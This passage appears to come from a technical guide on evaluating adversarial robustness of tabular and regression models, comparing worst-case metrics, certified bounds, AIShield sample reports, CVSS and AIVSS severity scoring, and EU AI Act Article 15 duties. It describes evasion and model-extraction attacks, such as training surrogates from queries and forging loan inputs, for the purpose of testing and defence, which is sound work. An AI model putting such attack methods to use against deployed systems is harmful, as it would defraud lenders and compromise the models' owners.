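Several alternatives to an average over attacks keep more of the information:

| Measure | What it keeps | What it loses | Regression form |
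| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst single attack | The most effective method | Rows that only other attacks flip | Largest average change in the output |
| Worst attack for each row | Every flip that any attack found | Flips that all the attacks missed | Largest change found for each row |
| Success against budget | How success grows with the budget | A simple ranking | Change in the output against budget |
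| Smallest distance | A result for every budget | How far the output could move beyond the threshold | Smallest input change that moves the output by a set tolerance |
| Certified bound | A guarantee against every attack in the permitted range | Often precision | Guaranteed range for the output |

AURORA's worst case uses the single strongest attack across the whole dataset. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst result for each row across all attacks and then averaging over the rows. Suppose three attacks each flip 4 of 10 applications, and between them they flip 9. The average and the strongest single attack both give 40%, while the row-by-row figure is 90%. If 100 attacks each flipped a different one of 100 rows, the strongest attack would have a success rate of only 1%, even though every row is vulnerable.

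*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that, in practice, the worst single attack often comes close to the row-by-row result, but it still recommends the row-by-row method. This takes no extra work if the tester has saved the altered rows, but the result is only a lower limit. For a classifier, the tester should count only feasible rows before taking the worst one.

*Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to several kinds of attack, writes the average and the row-by-row worst case as

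$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{a=1}^{k} \ell_a \qquad\qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}\max_{a}\ \ell_a$$

where $\ell_a$ is the model's loss on a row after attack $a$. It argues that the worst case may be more realistic for security, since an attacker would probably keep exploiting any weakness. The loss can be a squared error, so both formulas also work for regression. If three attacks move the applicant's predicted loss by €20, €80 and €5, her worst-case change is €80 and the average is €35.

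An average can hide lower robustness under a particular distance measure. Across ten image models in *Auto-ART* (2026), robustness averaged over several distance measures was 11.2 percentage points higher than robustness under the worst of them.

### Curves and smallest distances

A worst case at a single budget can still mislead. Suppose two of the lender's label models each refuse five applicants, and the smallest changes that would get them approved are known:

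| | Smallest changes | Approved at ε = 0.10 | At ε = 0.25 | At ε = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.05, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Model B | 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Model B is more robust at the smallest and largest budgets, and model A in between. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found such reversals among published image models. When they varied the budget for straight-line distance, 17 of 20 models for one dataset moved at least five places in the ranking.

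They recommend attacks that search for the smallest change, and for each row they keep the smallest distance any attack finds. These distances give the success rate at every budget, as in the table. The distances can also show that an attack isn't working. ZOO sets no fixed limit on how far a row can move, so its complete failure on a four-class model is better evidence of a problem with ZOO than of a robust model.

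Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing a budget by plotting the share of rows still classified correctly at each budget and measuring the area under the curve. If the curve runs until every row has flipped, this area equals the average smallest distance needed to flip a row, with rows that were wrong from the start counted as zero. The area is 0.31 for model A and 0.33 for model B. Because it is also a single score, it does not show the applicant whom model A approves after a change of only 0.05.

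*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a second curve, which plots attack success against the number of queries or iterations. This matters for tabular models too. In botnet tests by Simonetto and colleagues, one network looked robust until the attack search ran longer.

For a regression model, a curve of attack success against budget still needs a tolerance for the change in output, and it can be uninformative. The output of the linear model with weights of 3, −2 and 0.5 can change by up to 5.5 times the L-infinity budget. With a tolerance of 0.55, the success rate jumps from 0% just below a budget of 0.1 to 100% at 0.1, provided the altered rows are feasible. Plotting the largest change in output against the budget needs no tolerance and gives a straight line with a slope of 5.5.

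*Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* (2024) measures something similar by averaging the change over several altered copies of each row. It also mentions using the maximum instead, as a worst-case measure. The maximum is better for a security test, although over a few copies it can still fall well short of the true worst case.

### Certified bounds for numerical outputs

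A certified bound covers attacks that nobody has tried. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) calls a regression model robust at a given row if no input within distance $\varepsilon$ moves the output by more than $\delta$. The definition for classifiers needs no $\delta$ because the class has to stay the same. For a tree ensemble, the exact output range over inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the row is enough to determine whether the model is robust there for any $\delta$.

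For neural networks, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify a smoothed model, which returns the average prediction over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every column and the predictions on the noisy copies have a variance of at most $C$, the smoothed output stays within a tolerance $\theta$ for any change with a straight-line length below

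$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{C}\right)}$$

Suppose the lender's loss model is a neural network, the noise is 0.25 in scaled units, and the noisy predictions have a standard deviation of €50. For a tolerance of €100, $R$ is 0.32. If nothing else changes, a false income would therefore have to be off by more than about €5,000 to move the smoothed prediction by €100.

Zhang and Frank tighten the bound by also using the slope $G$ of the smoothed model. The largest possible shift for a change of length $r$ is then

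$$\sqrt{C - \sigma^2 G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - r^2/\sigma^2} + rG$$

If the slope is €196 per scaled unit, nearly all the variation in the noisy predictions comes from a steady trend, and the certified distance rises from 0.32 to 0.38.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so the lender would have to use that model for its decisions. It also depends on estimates of $C$ and $G$ from random samples, so it holds with high probability, not certainty. A distance of 0.38 does not cover a change of employment status, which has a straight-line length of 1.41. Zhang and Frank tested the method on predicting the rotation of handwritten digits, so it is unknown how tight the bounds would be for a table of loans.

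## Why severity ratings do not compare across output kinds

AURORA calculates its score with a published formula. AIShield, the Bosch service, instead puts an alert level at the top of each report. In its sample reports from 2024, it rated three very different results "critical" and a fourth "low":

| Model | Attack | Headline result | Queries | Test cases | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
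| Tabular classifier | Evasion | 82% success | – | 100 | Critical |
| Tabular classifier | Extraction | 79% agreement | 80,000 | 2,058 | Critical |
| Forecasting model | Extraction | Relative RMSE of 0.05 | 50,000 | 31,439 | Critical |
| Image model | Extraction | Relative IoU of 58% | 500 | 78 | Low |

The image model marks the area an object covers. IoU (intersection over union) is the area two such markings share, divided by the area they cover together.

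AIShield's guide to these reports mentions only the levels "low" and "high" and gives no threshold for either. In another extraction sample, AIShield rated a surrogate as critical and reported its agreement as 73% in the summary and 74% in the text. Any agreement cutoff for that rating is therefore probably no higher than 73%, but this doesn't indicate what RMSE would count as critical.

The headline figures measure different things. In the tabular extraction report, AIShield's 79% is the share of rows on which the surrogate and the target agree. In the forecasting report, the headline figure is 0.05, which matches the surrogate's error against the actual values. AIShield gives the difference between the two models' forecasts as 0.0439, which rounds to 0.04. In the image report, AIShield's headline of 58% is also measured against the correct answer, as the surrogate's overlap with it, while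 the relative figure further down is 28%.

The low rating may also have more to do with the attack than with the model, since the tester sent only 500 queries. An attacker could probably afford more. At the price Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon, about a hundredth of a cent per query, 80,000 queries would cost $8.

### The evasion report

The 82% is the success rate at the largest budget in AIShield's test:

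| ε | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 8% | 18% | 32% | 76% | 78% | 82% |

A tester who stopped at a budget of 0.2 would have reported 32% for the same model. The report doesn't state which distance ε limits, but the altered rows show it. The straight-line (L2) length of the change is 0.100 at an attack strength of 10%, 0.200 at 20% and 0.300 at 30%, so ε is evidently an L2 budget. FraudBench uses an L-infinity budget of 0.1, which would allow an L2 length of up to 0.42 across this model's 18 columns. A fair comparison would therefore use a figure closer to AIShield's 78% than to its 18%, even before accounting for any differences in scaling.

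The 82% success rate comes from a small sample. AIShield measured the model's accuracy on 100 rows, and if it ran the attack on the same rows, the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 88%. The attack may have used only 50 rows, because all six success rates are even percentages, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times with 100 rows. With 50 rows, the interval is about 69% to 90%.

It is also unclear which model the attack fooled. The target is an XGBoost model, which has no useful gradient, but most of the attacks AIShield lists are gradient methods such as PGD. The table of success rates is headed "Strength Vs Efficacy on Extracted Model", so the tester probably attacked a surrogate. The success rate against the original model may be lower.

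A separate table for the original model doesn't settle this. It shows an accuracy of 0% when every row is altered, although an attack that fails on 18% of rows should leave an accuracy of at least 16%. AIShield may have included only the rows where the attack succeeded, but that wouldn't explain the table's 57% accuracy for a mixture of 80% original and 20% altered rows. The model gets 98% of the original rows right, so its accuracy on that mixture should be about 78%.

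None of the four altered rows in the report is feasible. Each one changes 15 or 16 of the 18 columns, including the job code and five national economic indicators. In one row, the largest change is to the number of people employed in the country. The success rate for rows that a customer could submit is unknown, and it could be far lower, as it was in FraudBench's Lending Club test when the attack ignored the rules.

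The harm from a flip is also unclear. The columns match a public dataset from a bank's telephone marketing campaign, where the model predicts whether a customer will open a deposit account. All four printed attacks change the answer from class 0 to class 1, which apparently means the bank would expect a sale to someone it would otherwise have ruled out, and might waste a phone call. Yet the report warns of "significant financial, legal, and reputational repercussions", the same wording used in the two critical extraction reports.

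### The extraction reports

The tabular surrogate's 79% agreement was measured on 2,058 test rows, so its margin of error is only about 2 percentage points. But there is no baseline from a constant surrogate, which always predicts the same class, to compare it with. Calculating that baseline requires the class shares, which are not in the summary or the tables of metrics, so a reader would have to look for them in the confusion matrix in the appendix.

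AIShield also reports an F1 score, meant to show performance on unbalanced classes. It is 0.79 for agreement, 0.78 for the target (accuracy 78%) and 0.75 for the surrogate (accuracy 75%). The match between F1 and accuracy for both models suggests that AIShield uses micro-averaged F1, which always equals accuracy when each row has exactly one label. If so, the F1 score adds no information about the classes.

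The two accuracies do provide a rough reference point. Two-class models that are right 78% and 75% of the time would agree on 64% of rows if their errors were unrelated:

$$0.78 \times 0.75 + 0.22 \times 0.25 = 0.64$$

In practice, models trained on similar data make many of the same mistakes, so a competitor who never queried the target would probably get more than 64%. We don't know how much of the remaining gap to 79% comes from the 80,000 queries.

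The report lists identical settings for the target and the surrogate, including 100,000 trees and a minimum child weight of 300, which an outsider would be unlikely to guess. Either the test gave the attacker more knowledge than the label "blackbox" implies, or the report lists one model's settings twice.

For the forecasting surrogate, the missing figure is the spread of the outputs, without which readers can't normalise the relative RMSE of 0.0439.

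The surrogate forecasts clearly worse than the original: AIShield reports an error against the actual values of 0.05 for the surrogate and 0.01 for the original. Both figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 11. A customer who needs accurate forecasts would have little reason to switch to this copy, whereas the tabular surrogate loses only 3 percentage points of accuracy. The two surrogates therefore have the same rating even though they differ greatly as replacements for the original product.

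### A common scale for surrogates

One way to compare the two surrogates is to measure how far each improves on its constant baseline. For a classifier with agreement $a$ and a baseline of $b$, that is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

For a numerical output, the corresponding measure is $R^2$. Both measures are 0 for the constant surrogate and 1 for a perfect copy. The next table applies them to AIShield's results under different assumptions about the missing figures:

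| Surrogate | Assumption | Improvement on baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tabular, 79% agreement | Most common answer has a share of 50% | 0.58 |
| Tabular, 79% agreement | Share of 65% | 0.40 |
| Tabular, 79% agreement | Share of 79% | 0 |
| Forecasting, RMSE 0.0439 | Standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Forecasting, RMSE 0.0439 | Standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Forecasting, RMSE 0.0439 | Standard deviation of 0.05 | 0.23 |

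Either surrogate could be the better copy. The constant baseline may also be too easy to beat for forecasts. If a series changes slowly, an attacker can predict that the next value will equal the last one and come close without sending any queries.

Even if all the missing figures were available, values between 0 and 1 would mean different things for the two output kinds. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the forecasting surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.81, but its RMSE is only 56% lower than the constant surrogate's. Both are reasonable measures of the improvement, but compared with a tabular surrogate that scores 0.58, the forecasting surrogate looks much better by $R^2$ and slightly worse by RMSE reduction.

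The tester therefore has to consider what the attacker wants to do with the copy. If the attacker wants to avoid paying for the original, the tester should measure how much accuracy a customer loses by switching. If the attacker wants to prepare evasion attacks, the tester can use each copy to craft altered rows, submit them to the model it was copied from, and count how many produce the output the attacker wants.

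Converting outputs into decisions helps when both models lead to the same kind of decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted loss above €1,600. The tester can then measure how often a surrogate of the loss model gives the same decision as the original, and compare that rate with the one for the label model. A surrogate with an RMSE of €200 would match nearly every decision if most predictions were near €500 or €4,000, but would get many wrong if they clustered around €1,600. The result applies only to this cutoff and this group of applicants.

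### The same gain from two models

When decisions differ in kind, money is the most obvious common unit. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) defines an attack's utility as the attacker's gain minus the cost of altering the row. It lets attackers spend more on rows that would bring a larger gain. In its experiments, defences that treated every row as equally important could make a model less robust against attackers who valued some rows more than others.

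Suppose one lender uses an approval model and refuses 100 applicants. Another accepts 100 similar applicants and uses a pricing model, which adds each person's predicted loss to the price of the loan. Each applicant could forge a payslip at a cost of €150, and the tester finds the best feasible row that the forgery allows.

The attack gets 20 applicants approved by the first lender. Approval is worth €600 to each of them because the next-best offer would cost that much more. At the second lender, the predicted loss falls by €700 for 10 applicants and by €100 for the other 90, and the price falls by the same amount. A conventional report would give a success rate of 20% for one model and an average change of €160 for the other. In terms of money, the comparison is:

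| | Approval model | Pricing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who gain at least €600 | 20 | 10 |
| Total gain before costs | €12,000 | €16,000 |
| Applicants for whom forgery pays | 20 | 10 |
| Their total gain after costs | €9,000 | €5,500 |
| Lender's loss from those applicants | €3,000 | €7,000 |

The approval model is twice as vulnerable if the attacker's goal is a gain of at least €600. It is also more attractive to attackers after costs. But the pricing lender loses more than twice as much money, because it loses every euro that an applicant saves. The approval lender loses €150 on each wrongly approved loan, assuming an expected default loss of €1,650 and earnings of €1,500.

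These results depend on several assumptions that an attack test doesn't check. The largest is that applicants know in advance whether forgery will work for them, for instance because they have a good surrogate model. If nobody knew and all 100 applicants forged a payslip, at a total cost of €15,000, they would lose €3,000 overall at the approval lender but still gain €1,000 at the pricing lender.

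The value of approval also depends on what other lenders offer. If the next-best loan cost only €100 more, nobody would pay €150 to get approved, even though the model's decision would flip just as often. The pricing result assumes the lender passes on every change in the predicted loss. If it passed on only half, the 10 largest gains would fall from €700 to €350 and none would reach the €600 goal.

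The calculation also leaves out punishment. A 10% chance of a €5,000 penalty costs an applicant €500 on average. Each approved applicant would then lose €50 by forging, and each of the 10 who get the large price cut would gain only €50. A lender could reasonably disagree with any of these figures and substitute its own, but it can't adjust a "critical" rating that way.

### CVSS and the copied spam filter

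Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, CVSS captures the main technical characteristics of software, hardware and firmware flaws. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the vulnerable system, how difficult the attack is, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

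One entry in the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures combines extraction with evasion. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a Proofpoint email filter that wrote its scores into email headers. Attackers could collect the scores, train a copy of the filter, and use the copy to write malicious emails that got better scores. The entry is a counterexample to NVIDIA's view that such failures don't belong in the catalogue.

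INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a CVSS score of 3.7 ("low") under version 3 and 4.3 ("medium") under version 2. The version 3.1 entry at Intruder, a security company, explains the low score. It records a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, although the attack was meant to get malicious emails past the filter.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies CVSS to attacks on language models. Its eight extraction attacks received only two scores, 6.8 for five of them and 8.6 for the other three. The only difference in the inputs is whether the attack's complexity is high or low. The 6.8 and Proofpoint's 3.7 result from different judgements about the impact:

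| Impact of a remote, difficult attack without login | CVSS 3.1 score | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small loss of confidentiality (Proofpoint) | 3.7 | Low |
| Small loss of confidentiality and of integrity | 4.8 | Medium |
| Large loss of confidentiality | 5.9 | Medium |
| Large loss of confidentiality, with effects beyond the attacked component (language models) | 6.8 | Medium |

The scores of 4.8 and 5.9 come from the standard formula and are not published ratings.

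CVSS has no input for fidelity, normalised error or success rate. AIShield's tabular and forecasting surrogates would probably get the same score, and so would a perfect copy of the lender's linear loss model, unless the assessor thought that nine queries made the attack less complex. An easy remote evasion attack on a loan model scores 5.3 if the assessor rates the loss of integrity as low and 7.5 if they rate it as high. The formula doesn't help them choose between the two ratings, whether the model outputs a label or a number.

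FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* says that base scores describe the worst case without reference to a particular system. It recommends adding information about current threats and the organisation's own environment. The lender's score could then reflect how important its loan model is, but a tester would still have to use judgement to convert an attack rate into one of a few levels.

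### Schemes made for AI

Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems covers evasion, extraction, membership inference and attribute inference, but not poisoning. It rates model theft by how confidential the model is. Theft is critical for a confidential model, important for one in the "general" category and low for a public one. This scale works equally well whether the model outputs labels, probabilities or numbers. The guide rates inference attacks by how sensitive the training data is. For confidential records, attribute inference is important and membership inference is moderate.

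Microsoft counts an extraction or inference attack as a vulnerability only if the attacker reaches a "sufficient" level of confidence or accuracy, but it gives no number for that level. A 79% surrogate could therefore be a critical vulnerability or not a vulnerability.

Microsoft rates evasion attacks by their consequences for security. An attack is critical if it lets someone steal another user's data or act with another user's privileges, without that user doing anything. The guide appears to assign no severity to an attack that only changes the model's output. An applicant who gets a loan with a forged payslip steals no data and takes over no account, so her attack would have no rating even if it cost the lender thousands. An earlier version (Microsoft, 2023) also usually excluded attacks that affect only the attacker. These rules make sense for Microsoft's own online services, but a lender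 can't adopt them unchanged.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March. It is for AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act through other software. OWASP starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score $B$ and adds part of the gap to 10:

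$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10-B)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot T\right)\cdot M$$

Here $F$ is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy and access to tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. $T$ depends on whether working attacks exist, and $M$ reflects the strength of existing protections.

A plain tabular model has few of these factors. Suppose the base score for evasion of the lender's probability model is 5.3. The model approves loans without human review, which gives 1 for autonomy, and its reasoning is partly opaque, which gives 0.5. With the default values of 0.97 for $T$ and 1 for $M$, the score is

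$$5.3 + 4.7 \times 0.15 \times 0.97 \approx 6.0$$

It stays in the medium band, and the loss model would get the same score if it also made decisions automatically. OWASP warns users not to average scores across findings, because a step from 5 to 6 isn't the same increase in risk as a step from 9 to 10. That is good advice, but the formula adds and multiplies scores as if the steps were equal.

An earlier, more general draft by OWASP fits tabular models better because it scores resistance to evasion directly. A model gets 0 if it has formally verified robustness against a wide range of attacks, and 0.1 to 0.3 if it withstands most known ones. The lender could use a verifier to support a 0 for a tree ensemble, but the draft doesn't specify a perturbation budget. For a regression model, the tester would also have to choose how much the output may change.

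Schemes also define "critical" differently. In OWASP's scheme, which takes its bands from CVSS, critical starts at 9.0, and none of the extraction scores above reaches that level. Microsoft, however, rates the theft of any confidential model critical, and AIShield gives the same rating to surrogates with 73% agreement.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and its Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, all three must be at an "appropriate" level throughout the system's lifetime. Developers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They also need measures against cyberattacks, including poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality, which presumably include membership and attribute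 inference.

Attack tests cover only some causes of unintended outputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes from others, such as a change in the population the model is used on. A lender's model that withstands every evasion test could still produce unintended outputs if a recession changed who applies for loans.

These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed them. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cobalt, another law firm, names creditworthiness assessment among these uses. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital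 Omnibus on AI has been published*. That later date could matter for tabular models in medical devices.

Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate, fidelity or membership advantage. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the technical detail, but they are behind schedule, which the European Union (2026) gives as one reason for the postponement. Cobalt describes the standards as still in development, so the lender apparently has no finished standard from which to take a numerical threshold, and it is unclear whether the drafts contain any.

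*Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article of that name into yes-or-no checks. One is whether the developer has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and another is whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A lender could answer yes to the second check whether those tests showed a success rate of 8% or 82%.
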